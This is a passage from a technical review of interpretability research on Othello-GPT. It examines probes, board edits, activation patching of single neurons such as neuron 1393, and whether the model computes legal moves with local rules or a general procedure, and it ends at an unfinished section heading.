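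Circuit theorists face a similar problem. A circuit accepts inputs of one fixed size, so adding numbers of any length takes a family of circuits, one for each length. If the circuits can differ arbitrarily, the family may not correspond to any algorithm, and it could even encode the answers to problems that no program can solve. Theorists therefore often require the family to be uniform, which means that one program can generate the circuit for every size. By this standard, a set of parallel checks is an algorithm if a short description generates them all. The complete list of 960 rules meets this standard because the single formula from which the count began generates every rule.

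The choice between "an algorithm" and "a bag of rules" makes more sense as a question about measurable properties, and it is badly posed if it only concerns what individual neurons appear to do. At least three measurable properties matter here.

### Three marks of generality

If a researcher disables a component of a general procedure, the model should get worse at predicting legal moves all over the board, because many squares, directions and run lengths depend on that component. Disabling a local rule should affect one square, and only on boards where that rule's pattern is the one that makes the move legal. A model can fall anywhere between these extremes, depending on how many patterns rely on each component. For the reasons above, a low number may also reflect the limits of the transformer's design.

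*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) adopts Daniel Dennett's idea that a pattern is real if a finite description of it is shorter than a list of all the cases and predicts them much better than chance. Even a list of local rules captures a real pattern by this standard, because it replaces some 10³⁰ boards with 960 entries. A single template for all the entries is much shorter. A researcher could test how well such a template describes a trained network by measuring how accurately it predicts what each component does, given only the square, direction and run length. A network with many exceptions, duplicates and half-correct rules would need a long description even if its outputs were nearly perfect.

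If no training game contains a certain line pattern, nothing in training directly rewards a rule for it. A model that learns each rule separately should then fail on that pattern, while one that has learned the general procedure should succeed. On ordinary boards, a complete list of rules and the general procedure would give the same results, so a test to distinguish them has to control what the model sees during training.

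A mechanism can have some of these properties without the others. A complete and perfectly regular list has a short description but no shared parts, and the way it arose may or may not extend to new patterns. The adding circuit is in the same position. In practice, success on new patterns probably matters most, because it determines whether the model can be trusted beyond its training data.

### What interventions can establish

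Research on other networks has raised broader doubts about inferring a mechanism from interventions. One is that an intervention can succeed by a route the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a tiny network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. Only the third unit carries x to the output, because the first has no effect on the output and the second, which could affect it, is always zero.

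Suppose we now run the network on x = 1 and patch in the activation from x = 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally. Only the first unit differs between the two inputs along this direction, and the patch splits that difference equally between both units. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Replacing the input with 5 would have produced the same output, although the patch never changed the third unit, which normally carries the input to the output.

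Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on sentences that mention two people and should end with the name of one of them. They searched the neurons of an MLP layer for a direction that would switch the model's answer when patched. The best one reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot influence the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%, so most of the effect had depended on that part. A direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average, and by 127.5% after the same removal.

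The board edits in Othello-GPT are fairly safe from this illusion. They act on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the illusion less likely, and their directions come from probes trained on the contents of squares, not from a search for directions that produce a desired output. Patching directions among the neurons of an MLP would be riskier. Each MLP in Othello-GPT maps 2,048 neuron values to 512 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in the neuron space have no effect on the MLP's output, the same fraction as in GPT-2 Small.

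In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute that these cases are illusions. They apply the same removal test to the third unit of the copying network, which clearly carries the signal. The patch from 1 to 5 then gives an output of only 1.8, so the test would reject the correct answer too. In their view, the network supports more than one valid description, much as x − x + x can be read as copying x in two ways. Makelov and colleagues partly agree about the toy network, where rotating the hidden units makes the supposedly illusory direction the real one. They think larger models are different because the two routes run through different components there. Both sides accept that the right output after an intervention does not by itself identify the usual mechanism, and this matters more for Othello-GPT than their disagreement.

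A second doubt is that researchers may have too much freedom in matching a network to an algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) study a method that translates a network's activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm. The method counts the algorithm as a correct description of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm and the corresponding activations in the network always leads to the same output. They prove that if the translation can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm matches every network that solves the task. In practice, even networks that do not solve the task can match perfectly. With a flexible enough translation, language models with random weights matched an algorithm for a name-completion task 100% of the time.

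Restricting the translation to a linear one helps, because linear translations came close to a perfect match only after the model was trained, and the match improved along with the model's ability. Flexible translations failed when the test sentences used names missing from the data used to fit them, which suggests that they had partly memorised that data. These results are another reason to prefer the linear edits of Othello-GPT to the original nonlinear ones.

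But the linearity of a probe supports claims about the board much better than it would support claims about how legality is computed. Suppose a researcher looks for the general procedure by probing for its intermediate variable, whether the run next to C0 in a given direction is flanked. In a network that contains only a list of local rules, at most one of C0's patterns in that direction can be present at a time, since the first square that isn't YOURS ends the run. Adding up the corresponding neurons therefore gives 1 if the run is flanked and 0 if it isn't. A linear probe would read the variable perfectly, and editing the variable would change the prediction for C0 as expected, so the network would pass the test for a general procedure even though it contains only local rules.

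Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, show how common such ambiguity can be. They trained very small networks on logical functions and searched exhaustively for explanations. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It contained 85 subnetworks that could each compute XOR perfectly on its own. On average, a subnetwork's neurons could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in 536 ways, giving about 45,500 interpretations in total. Méloux and colleagues also started from two different algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that behaved like their intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

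These tests are stricter than scoring edits on the output alone, because they also compare what happens inside the network. Even so, fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one explanation that matched perfectly, and the typical number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the ambiguity, at least up to four functions. Othello-GPT has to compute the legality of 60 squares at once, which may constrain it in a similar way, but it is also far larger than these networks.

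Méloux and colleagues ask whether a unique explanation is necessary, and suggest that for some purposes an explanation only needs to predict the network's behaviour and help people control it. By that standard, either account of Othello-GPT is enough for someone who only wants to know what an edit will cause. The choice between them matters for predicting which moves fail when a component is missing, or what the model does with a pattern it has never seen. Those are also the cases where the marks of generality can be measured.

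### How advocates of the world-model reading answer

Many researchers take the editing experiments as evidence that Othello-GPT has a world model, an internal representation of the situation that it uses to make predictions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls Othello-GPT the best-known case, citing its legal predictions, the probes and the edits. This evidence doesn't specify how the model gets from the board to the moves. An advocate can reply that it doesn't have to, because the claim is that the model represents the board and uses that representation, however it does so.

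Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, make the most careful version of this case. They argue that simple linear probes can read the board, that the edits succeed, and that the layout of the probe directions resembles the layout of the board. When they projected the directions onto two dimensions, neighbouring squares came out next to each other, with rows and columns forming rough lines. A layout like this might make it easier for a network to treat "one step down and right" the same way everywhere, which would suit a general procedure. This is the least secure of their arguments, because they did not test whether the model uses the layout, and they note that Li and colleagues saw a weaker version of it even in probes trained on random projections of the moves.

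Beckmann and Queloz also distinguish between tracking the state of the world and grasping its principles. They say a network grasps principles only when a compact circuit has replaced a collection of memorised facts, and they classify Othello-GPT as tracking state. Their position is therefore compatible with a model that represents the board accurately and uses hundreds of local rules to work out legal moves from it. They expect mechanisms of different quality to coexist in one network, and suggest that Othello-GPT may switch to simpler heuristics in the last moves of a game, when few squares are empty and computing the full board may no longer be worthwhile.

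Freeborn reaches a similar view from a different starting point. Freeborn holds that understanding comes in degrees, and that deep networks often have a fractured kind, in which many locally reliable fragments take the place of a few reusable principles. A network that applied 960 separate rules to a shared board would be a clear example. It would understand Othello well enough to play legally on boards that no game can reach, but might still fail on a single diagonal missing from its training games.

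## Whether the model finishes the board before it picks moves

Othello-GPT's layers don't divide the work quite as cleanly as the two-step procedure of Singh and colleagues suggests. If they did, the board would be complete after some layer. Two things would follow, and neither holds exactly: one edit at that point would be enough to change the predictions, and the legal moves would never be right before the board was.

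Whether the model finishes computing the board before it starts on legal moves is evidence about how it computes legality. A procedure that ran once over the whole board could start only after every square had been computed, whereas a local rule could start once the squares on its own line had been computed.

### Why one edit is often not enough

Li and colleagues repeat their edit at successive layers because the next layer can restore a flipped disc's old colour. In their example, they edited C3 after layer 4, and the old colour was back after layer 5. Since each layer only adds to the residual stream, layer 5 must have added something that outweighed the edit.

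The interventions worked best as a series of five edits, one after each layer from 3 to 7. Starting earlier changes vectors that don't yet reliably represent the board, and starting too late leaves the model too few layers to adjust its moves.

The reversal may occur because layer 5 adds the same evidence for the old colour whether or not the disc has been edited. In that case, the layer is still computing the board as it normally does, and the first edit came too early. Alternatively, layer 5 may add more of this evidence after an edit, which would be self-repair. Comparing what layer 5 adds with and without the edit would distinguish these explanations, but a probe reading of the edited run alone does not.

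Nanda and colleagues saw a similar dependence with vector addition, where the predictions changed only when they edited enough layers. One possible explanation they offer is that the edit leaves related information in place. The added vector changes the stream along one direction, but earlier layers may have written other facts about the same disc, such as whether the latest move flipped it, and later layers may use those too. Their other explanation is self-repair, which researchers had already found in language models.

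Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, disabled single attention heads in language models of several families and sizes. Later components made up for part of the lost effect. How much they made up for varied a lot between prompts, and sometimes they overcorrected. If Othello-GPT behaves similarly, a single edit would lose a different share of its effect in each game, which might be one reason Nanda had to keep adjusting the edit's strength.

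Othello-GPT's training gives another reason to expect redundancy. Nanda points out that it used dropout on the attention patterns and on what the layers add to the residual stream. If this led the model to store extra copies of a fact, editing one copy would leave the others unchanged. Nanda also saw signs that the last MLP compensated when other parts of the model were patched. Dropout can't be the only cause, though, because language models trained without it also compensate for changes to their components.

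One sign of a general procedure is that disabling a component causes errors all over the board. But if backup components take over, the damage may be small or limited to a few squares, even when many squares normally depend on the disabled component. A narrow effect is therefore weaker evidence for a local rule in Othello-GPT than it would be in a model without backups.

Nanda, Baldwin, and Brodjian and colleagues all had some success with a single edit, so leftover information and self-repair don't always prevent one from working. The number of layers an edit needs probably depends on its size and accuracy as well as on the model.

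Most benchmarks edit every layer, so they don't help settle whether the model finishes the board before it picks moves. Lee and colleagues (2026) edited every layer and got near-zero error counts even when they changed several squares at once. But they tried all combinations of strengths from 0.25 to 2.5 for each test case, so their result is better evidence that a suitable edit exists than that a fixed method can find it. Chawla and colleagues list single-layer tests and compensation as open problems.

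### Which layers respond to an edit

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu edited the model's activations one layer at a time. They took a partial game and two possible next moves, gave the model the second move, and then changed its activations to match the board after the first. If the model uses the edited board, its logits should resemble those it produces after the first move. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. They compared the similarity before and after the edit, averaging over 50 games.

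The edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect in the last two layers, although the linear probe classifies 99.5% of squares correctly there. The architecture is enough to explain this for layer 7, because only the final matrix comes after it, and a matrix can't compute whether several conditions all hold at once.

The failure after layer 6 is more informative because layer 7 still follows, and a single MLP has enough neurons for all 960 rules. The model could therefore have left all its line checking to layer 7, but it apparently does most of it earlier. The board stays readable in the residual stream afterwards because nothing has to erase it.

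The attention heads suggest a similar division. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu sorted the heads by which moves they attend to. Heads that attend to one player's moves made up at least 87% of the total in each of layers 2 to 5, but only 22% in layer 6 and 27% in layer 7. These heads probably supply the information the model uses to work out MINE and YOURS. The researchers conclude that the board is largely final from layer 4 onwards, but by their own count at least 87% of the heads in layer 5 still attend to one player's moves.

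They also trained models with between one and eight layers. The smallest, with one layer and one head, chose a legal move 94.9% of the time. A linear probe could read much of the board from its activations, but editing the board didn't change its predictions. This is not very surprising, because after the only layer, there is again just the final matrix left to act on the edit. A one-layer model can't work out the flips in one layer and the legal moves in the next, so it must reach 95% by some simpler method. A larger model could contain such methods too, alongside any general procedure. A model with four layers and one head already responded to edits much like the full model.

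Baldwin's whole-board replacements worked best after layers 3 and 4. After an early replacement, the board mostly reverted to that of the real game. After a late one, the new vector lacked information that the model needed to compute legal moves. Because the new vector contained only a board, this second failure suggests that the model had already stored partial results about legality, which the replacement erased. Baldwin's probe was most accurate after layer 5, so the best layer for reading the board is not necessarily the best one for changing it. Cao and colleagues also read the board after layer 5 because accuracy is high there.

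Baldwin also edited whose turn it was, which the model represents along a separate direction. Switching the turn after layer 0 had no immediate effect on the board, but over the middle layers the model rebuilt the board for the other player, with some mistakes. Its predictions were nearly right for the new player, though they included two illegal moves. Even a switch after layer 2 led to a fairly coherent board. In these examples, the turn affects the board and the board affects the moves, as the two-step view predicts.

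The model doesn't seem to switch from computing the board to choosing moves at a single layer. Nanda found that some edits had to be made before layer 4, while in other cases the model hadn't finished computing the board by layer 5, and wondered whether the switch might happen at a different layer for each square. If so, the model would have to check for legal moves across several layers or use incomplete information about the board. Local rules would fit this well, because each could be applied just after the squares it depends on had been computed. A general procedure would have to run more than once, or run only after the last square had been computed.

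### Legal moves that come before the board

Nanda and colleagues compared when the board was right with when the moves were right. For each position, they applied a linear probe to every layer and noted the earliest one at which the probe got all 64 squares right. They also applied the model's final matrix to the residual stream after each layer through layer 7, and noted the earliest layer at which the top N squares were exactly the N legal moves.

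For most of the first half of the game, the model's board state was correct at an earlier layer than its legal moves. In the first few moves, both were sometimes correct at the same layer, perhaps because the model had memorised the openings. From about move 30, the legal moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board state, and this happened more often towards the end of the game.

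Averages over all positions show how much the two processes overlap. The figures for moves use the final matrix in the same way, but check only the top prediction:

| After layer | Squares read correctly (%) | Top move illegal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.9 | 21.5 |
| 1 | 94.8 | 15.2 |
| 2 | 97.2 | 11.2 |
| 3 | 98.3 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 99.0 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 99.4 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 99.6 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 99.5 | 0.1 |

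After layer 0, the top move is already legal in more than three quarters of positions, compared with about 14% for a randomly initialised network. The model's top move is therefore usually legal long before its board is accurate. The table also gives some weak support to the two-step picture, because the largest relative drops in illegal moves come once the board is nearly complete. Each of layers 1 to 4 divides the rate of illegal moves by about 1.4 to 1.6, while each of layers 5 to 7 divides it by more than 3.

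One objection to the timing comparison is that it sets too strict a standard for a finished board. A probe that read each square correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 64 right in only 53% of positions. Many of those squares also don't matter. When one empty square is left, at most 25 other squares lie on a line with it, so the colours of at least 38 discs don't affect whether the move is legal.

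Nanda and colleagues therefore tried two looser criteria. One required only 90% of the board to be right, and the other required only the minimum set, meaning the squares that make each legal move playable. For White's move to C3 in the opening example, those are C3, D3 and E3. Under both criteria, the model still sometimes computed its moves before the board when it was late in the game. The minimum set is less than the model needs, since it leaves out the squares that make other moves illegal.

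The methods are also better suited to detecting the board than legal moves. Each layer has its own trained probe for the board, whereas training fitted the final matrix, which is used to detect legal moves, only to the output of layer 7. If that matrix detects legal moves in earlier layers anyway, those layers probably contain the information. The board result is less secure, because a linear probe can miss a square that the model stores in another form.

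Probe accuracy also falls near the end of the game, and in a growing share of positions no layer yields a fully correct board. Nanda and colleagues can't tell whether the model stops computing the full board because it has an easier way to find legal moves, or learned an easier way because the board had become too hard to compute. Both explanations are consistent with training, which rewards correct moves but not a correct board.

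### Several circuits, refinement or shortcuts

Late in the game, there may well be an easier way to find legal moves than working out the whole board first. As the board fills up, an empty square becomes more likely to be legal. If four empty squares remain and all four are legal, a model that simply listed the empty squares would be right, and it could do so after the attention heads of layer 0. Nanda and colleagues suggest that when some empty squares are illegal, the model might combine EMPTY with simple features, such as whether MINE discs surround the square or whether it is on the border. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu similarly guess that the model may rely on "surface statistics" in late games, which would explain why their edits had less effect there.

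The model still uses its board in the second half of the game, though. Nanda and colleagues edited 1,000 positions after move 30 and got an average of 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without an edit. That average is almost as low as the 0.10 for flips in their main benchmark. It amounts to 56 wrong squares, so at least 94% of cases had no mistake. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the late-game result from Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, because they edited only one layer and Nanda and colleagues edited every layer. The sample also covers the whole second half of the game, so the average could hide weaker effects in the last few moves.

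From these findings, Nanda and colleagues suggest that Othello-GPT contains multiple circuits, one that uses the board and others that find moves more directly. The successful edits don't prove this. A shortcut that detects an EMPTY square among MINE discs reads some of the same directions as a circuit that checks whole lines, so adding a vector at every layer changes the input to both. The edits do rule out a late-game method that doesn't depend on the edited discs and overrides everything else.

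They also consider gradual refinement, in which each layer improves a rough answer and the later layers use the board to correct it. Besides the steady gains in the table, they found similar probe directions across layers, as one would expect if successive layers keep improving the same representation. Refinement explains the data with the fewest assumptions. It doesn't by itself explain why the early answer is so often perfect late in the game, but simple shortcuts for crowded boards would. The two explanations are compatible, and neither requires fully separate circuits. To show that the circuits are separate, a researcher would have to disable one and show that the other still worked.

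Refinement is compatible with a general procedure if that procedure can run on an incomplete board or run several times. Shortcuts for nearly full boards would be evidence against a single procedure, because they would be extra rules that work only in part of the game. But they would be weak evidence about the midgame, where many empty squares are illegal moves and counting empty squares isn't enough to find the legal ones.

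### Edits in chess models

Chess models can help show whether these difficulties are specific to Othello-GPT. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) trained a 12-layer model on 94 million online chess games. To remove the piece the model was most likely to move, they subtracted that piece's probe vector. They then added up the probability the model gave to legal continuations on the edited board.

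With linear probes, this total averaged 88.8%. This is an average probability, not the share of edits that worked, though Davis and colleagues call it an 88% success rate. They also tried sparse autoencoders, networks that learn without labels to describe each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Edits based on these features had almost no effect. They scored about 41%, and the unedited model already scores 41.0% because it gives some probability to moves that don't involve the missing piece.

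The direction of the edit matters. The linear edits left the model's top choice unchanged in 0.05% of cases, compared with 98.75% for random vectors of the same length. The sparse autoencoder had 12,288 features for each vector of 768 numbers, but Davis and colleagues say it failed because nothing in its training made those features correspond to pieces and squares. The model still used an internal board, so a failed edit may only mean, as in the Othello variants, that the researcher changed the vector in the wrong direction.

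Removing a piece is an easier test than flipping an Othello disc, since a model could score well just by suppressing one move and keeping the rest. One example from the same work is more demanding. In a chess game where White's pawn has moved to e4 and Black's to d5, the model gives 75.8% to capturing the black pawn. Davis and colleagues edited the board so that Black's pawns stood on d7 and e5 instead of d5 and e7, which left White's e4 pawn with nothing to capture and no free square ahead. The probability of moving that pawn became negligible, although the edit hadn't touched it. The model must have worked out the pawn's options from the squares around it, but it could again have used either a general procedure or a rule for that pawn on that square.

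Davis and colleagues also compared the activations for identical positions reached through different move orders. These were more alike than activations for unrelated positions, by about 0.5 to 1 standard deviations in early layers and more than 5 in some of the last layers. Activations in later layers therefore depend more on the position and less on the order of moves. This fits the leftover-information account, in which early layers still contain a lot of information about the move list.

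The right strength for an edit changes during a game. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, removed pieces in 500 chess games and tried strengths from 0 to 2, measured relative to the size of the model's normalised activation. At move x, the best strength was about

H(x) = 0.3 + 0.7e^(−x)

The intervention strength was 0.56 at move 1, 0.33 at move 3 and very close to 0.3 from move 5 onwards. After the first move, a strength of 0.3 put about 92% of the probability on legal continuations. The range of strengths that worked also narrowed as the game went on. Davis and Sukthankar suspect that later activations carry finer distinctions, which a strong edit overwrites.

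If the same is true of Othello-GPT, an edit of fixed strength could become less effective late in the game even if the model relied on its board representation as much as before. A weak effect late in the game would then be poor evidence that the model uses shortcuts, unless the researcher had tuned the edit's strength for each stage of the game.

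## Tracing one legal move to single neurons by activation patching

A board edit changes the input to the legality computation but not the computation itself. Learning how that computation works requires changing something inside it. Activation patching does this by copying an activation, such as the output of one neuron, from a run of the model on one input into a run on another. In 2023 Nanda used it to trace one legal move in one game and found that a single neuron out of roughly 16,000 could restore most of the model's score for that move.

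### Patching in two directions

Activation patching uses two inputs that differ in one important respect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) compares the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If copying an activation from the second run into the first moves the model's answer from Rome towards Paris, that activation must carry information about the landmark. The effect can't come from the language of the prompt or the kind of question, because both prompts share those. Ablation is less specific, because setting an activation to zero removes everything it encodes.

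Researchers call the input that produces the behaviour they are studying "clean" and the other one "corrupted". Copying the activation of one part of the model from the clean run into the corrupted run tests whether that part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these tests are not mirror images. Suppose a behaviour depends on two components, A and B, which are both on in the clean run and both off in the corrupted one:

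| Behaviour requires | Clean A into the corrupted run | Corrupted A into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | No effect, because B is still off | Behaviour lost |
| A or B | Behaviour restored | No effect, because B is still on |

A move in Othello is legal if all the conditions of at least one line pattern are met, so legality is an AND within each pattern and an OR across patterns. Two components that do the same job also behave like an OR because either one is enough, so a test for necessity can miss both.

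A component can be sufficient to restore a model's answer and still depend on earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's clean output is enough to bring back "Prize", because that output already reflects what the head did in the clean run.

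### One game with one changed move

A good pair of inputs is hard to find in Othello, because changing an early move alters the board for the rest of the game and can make later moves illegal. Nanda therefore took the first 30 moves of an arbitrary game and changed only the last one, from H0 to G0. C0 is a legal reply to H0 but not to G0. The game ending in H0 was the clean input, and the logit for C0 measured the effect of each patch:

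recovery = (patched logit − corrupted logit) / (clean logit − corrupted logit)

A recovery of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the logit.

The geometry of the board suggests why the last move matters to a square so far away. G0 is on a diagonal with F1 and E2, so a disc placed there can flip E2. H0 isn't on a line with E2 or D1. The relevant squares, from the point of view of the player who moves next, are then probably:

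| Last move | C0 | D1 | E2 | Is C0 legal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H0 (clean) | EMPTY | YOURS | MINE | Yes |
| G0 (corrupted) | EMPTY | YOURS | YOURS | No |

In the earlier example of this diagonal, C0 stayed legal after the same change to E2 because a MINE disc on F3 completed a longer line. Here, C0 becomes illegal, so no disc further along the diagonal can have completed a longer line.

Nanda first patched the outputs of whole layers. MLPs 5, 6 and 0 had large effects, attention layer 7 and MLP 4 had small ones, and the rest had none. MLP 0 probably matters because it processes the changed move, well before the model computes which discs flip. The effects of MLPs 5 and 6 fit the evidence from single-layer edits that the model checks lines mostly before layer 7.

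Nanda then looked inside the layers, at individual neurons and attention heads. Multiplying a neuron's output vector by the final matrix gives its direct contribution to each logit, excluding its effects through later layers. Only about ten neurons made a very different direct contribution to C0 in the two runs. Two of these were in layer 7, with differences of +2.43 and −2.47 that almost cancelled out. Among the attention heads, head 0 of layer 7 stood out in the patching results, but Nanda made little further progress in understanding it.

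Patching every neuron would have been slow, so Nanda tried those whose activations differed most between the runs. Copying their corrupted values into the clean run, one at a time, showed that none was necessary, although the layer 7 neurons mattered a little. By contrast, copying clean values into the corrupted run had large effects for several neurons, and patching neuron 1393 of layer 5 alone gave a recovery of about 75%.

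A 75% recovery in logits can be a much smaller recovery in probability. In one position that Singh and colleagues show, a legal move has a logit of about 8.6 and illegal moves are at about 2.2. A 75% recovery there would bring C0's logit to 7.0, making it more than 100 times as likely as an illegal move but only about a fifth as likely as an ordinary legal one. Measured in probability, the recovery would be about 20%. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer measures based on logits because components add to logits directly, while the effect of an addition on a probability depends on everything else in the sum.

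*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also found that the choice of metric and corrupted input can change what researchers conclude. Nanda's corrupted input is a good choice in this respect because it is an ordinary legal game. In the patched run, however, the board still has a YOURS disc on E2, but neuron 1393 fires as if the disc were MINE. The logit for C0 rises anyway, so the later layers can't be fully rechecking the line against the board.

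### What neuron 1393 detects

Nanda then tried to explain why neuron 1393 had such a large effect by comparing the vector of its input weights with the probe directions. The strongest matches were C0 EMPTY, D1 YOURS and E2 MINE. Together, these form the shortest line pattern on the diagonal down and to the right from C0.

The directions in Nanda's probe accounted for 64% of neuron 1393's input weights. The probe has 64 directions for MINE against YOURS and 60 for EMPTY, which together span at most 124 of the residual stream's 512 dimensions, so a random vector would have about 24% of its squared length in that span. The neuron is clearly tuned to the board, but more than a third of its input weights lie outside the probe's directions.

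Nanda found a similar result in the positions where neuron 1393 fired most. He ran the model on 50 games, about 3,000 positions, and examined the top 30. D1 was always YOURS and E2 always MINE, but the colours varied, with black on D1 and white on E2 in some positions and the reverse in others. This gave Nanda the idea that the model labels discs by player rather than by colour, and led to the linear probe. These positions are independent evidence for the pattern because Nanda noticed it before the probe existed.

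Looking only at the positions that activate the neuron most strongly can be misleading, because it leaves out the other 99% of positions. As a stricter test, Nanda compared the neuron's activations on all positions with the pattern and all positions without it. If the neuron simply detected the pattern, the activations of the two groups should separate cleanly. Nearly all the high activations came from positions with the pattern, but many positions with the pattern had negative activations. So the pattern is almost always necessary for strong firing, but it is not sufficient.

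Nanda suspected that the neuron detects a more specific feature, with some further condition. The unexplained part of its input weights might encode that condition. C0 is a legal move whenever the pattern is present, and the model rarely gets legal moves wrong, so something other than neuron 1393 must raise C0's logit when the pattern is present but the neuron does not fire.

The neuron strongly raises the logit for C0, as expected, but it also slightly raises the logit for D1, which can't be a legal move because it holds a YOURS disc whenever the neuron fires strongly. This may be harmless, because other components can lower the logits of occupied squares. It could also mean that the neuron has a second function, or that its direct effect on the logits is a poor guide to its effect through later layers.

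### Why no single neuron was necessary

If neurons added fixed amounts to the logit for C0, restoring neuron 1393 would raise the logit by as much as removing it from the clean run would lower it. Nanda's results were very lopsided, so the later layers must respond differently in the two cases.

Layer 7 accounts for at least part of this. One of its neurons strongly lowered the C0 logit in the clean run, and one did so in the corrupted run, but both effects were much weaker in the patched run. Part of the 75% therefore came from layer 7 lowering the C0 logit less than it does in either the clean or the corrupted run, and the total effect was considerably larger than neuron 1393's direct contribution. Some layer 6 neurons also changed, which may be a more normal part of how the model uses neuron 1393's output.

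Nanda guessed that the layer 7 response comes from training with dropout. It might instead come from a component that evens out the logits of legal moves, which would also reduce the effect of losing any one neuron.

Redundancy could produce the same asymmetry. If any one of several neurons can support C0, as in a logical OR, then removing one has little effect, but restoring one has a large effect. This fits Nanda's finding that several neurons had large effects in the corrupted run, and it would also explain how the model can still predict C0 when neuron 1393 is inactive.

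The redundancy is more likely to be in the components that read the board, or in results that earlier layers have already computed from it, than in the board representation itself. Singh and colleagues trained a linear probe for each square after layer 5, removed the probe's directions from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than guessing between three options, so at that depth later layers have no second linear copy of the board to use.

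Similar redundancy appears in a smaller Othello model that He, Ge and colleagues (2024) trained without dropout for *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The model has 6 layers and 1.2 million parameters. They broke each layer's output down into features from a learned dictionary and traced which earlier features contributed to later ones. In one case, the top three contributors to a board feature accounted for only a small part of its activation, and most of the other contributors had the same or nearly the same meaning.

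He and colleagues use a method that avoids patching, because patched activations can take a model outside its normal range and trigger backup behaviour. They add that neither their method nor patching can identify both inputs of an OR. This is true of removing the inputs one at a time, but restoring them one at a time identifies both if both are off in the corrupted run, as the table of AND and OR shows.

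### Where a patch has to go

Neuron 1393 looks like a local rule because it responds to one pattern at fixed squares and mainly supports the one move that the pattern makes legal. But the experiment measured only what happened to C0 after one changed move, so a general procedure could also contain a part that behaves this way in Nanda's game.

The patching experiment also tested only one of the three conditions. Patching traces the difference between two runs, and in both runs C0 is EMPTY and D1 is very probably YOURS. A component that depended only on those squares would have the same activation in each run and appear irrelevant. The evidence that neuron 1393 depends on C0 and D1 comes from its weights and the examples that activate it most strongly. Testing those conditions by patching would require pairs of games that differ in the state of D1 or in whether C0 is empty.

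The 75% figure may not be typical either, because Nanda selected neurons with large differences in activation and then followed up the one with the most striking effect. Other moves might depend on many neurons with small effects, and the same neuron might do much less in another game.

More examples would help, but only if the patches go to places where the two accounts make different predictions:

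| What the researcher patches | Prediction of local rules | Prediction of a general procedure | Can it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board representation | Legal moves of the new board | The same | No |
| The output of a whole MLP layer | Moves shift towards those of the other run | The same | No |
| A feature that means "C0 is legal" | C0 changes | C0 changes | No |
| One neuron, tested on one move | That move changes | That move changes | No |
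| One neuron, tested on many squares and lines | One square changes, for one or a few patterns | Many squares or lines change | Yes |

Patching the board representation tests which board information the legality computation uses. Patching a whole layer shows roughly where the computation happens, but not how, because a single layer could contain either mechanism. He and colleagues found features in their model's last MLP output that indicate that a particular square is legal. Patching one of these features wouldn't show which mechanism produced it, because any working mechanism has to produce something like it.

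The informative patches are on the components in between, which turn discs into legal moves, and they need comparisons across boards. For neuron 1393, one comparison would use positions where C0 is legal along column 0 or row C instead of the diagonal. Another would use the same three-disc diagonal starting from a different square. If the neuron implements a local rule, patching it should have little effect in either case. Patching would matter in the first comparison if the neuron handles C0 along every line, and in the second if it handles this diagonal direction everywhere on the board. Singh and colleagues later made the first kind of comparison by ablating groups of neurons.

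Testing neurons in groups matters because a general procedure could be spread over many neurons, each with a small effect. Patching them one at a time might then reveal nothing, or only the few that happen to match a recognisable pattern. Backup neurons cause a similar problem, since several neurons may have to change together before the model stops predicting a move.

Path patching, a more precise technique, changes what one component passes to another without changing what the first component passes to the rest of the model. A researcher could change E2 from MINE to YOURS only in the input to neuron 1393. If the neuron turned off, it would be reading E2 from the board. If it stayed on, it might be relaying a result that an earlier layer had already computed, and the researcher would have to look for the line check in that layer.

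## Neurons that detect particular lines of discs

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) searched the model's MLPs for neurons that, like neuron 1393, fire when certain line patterns are on the board. They found hundreds, which made them doubt whether the model has a single procedure for legality. Their best guess was that Othello-GPT had learned a bag of independent heuristics, though they couldn't rule out a compact algorithm alongside them. The local-rules account comes from this work. Singh and colleagues, who include two members of the earlier team, later automated the search and ablated the neurons in groups.

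### Matching neurons to patterns

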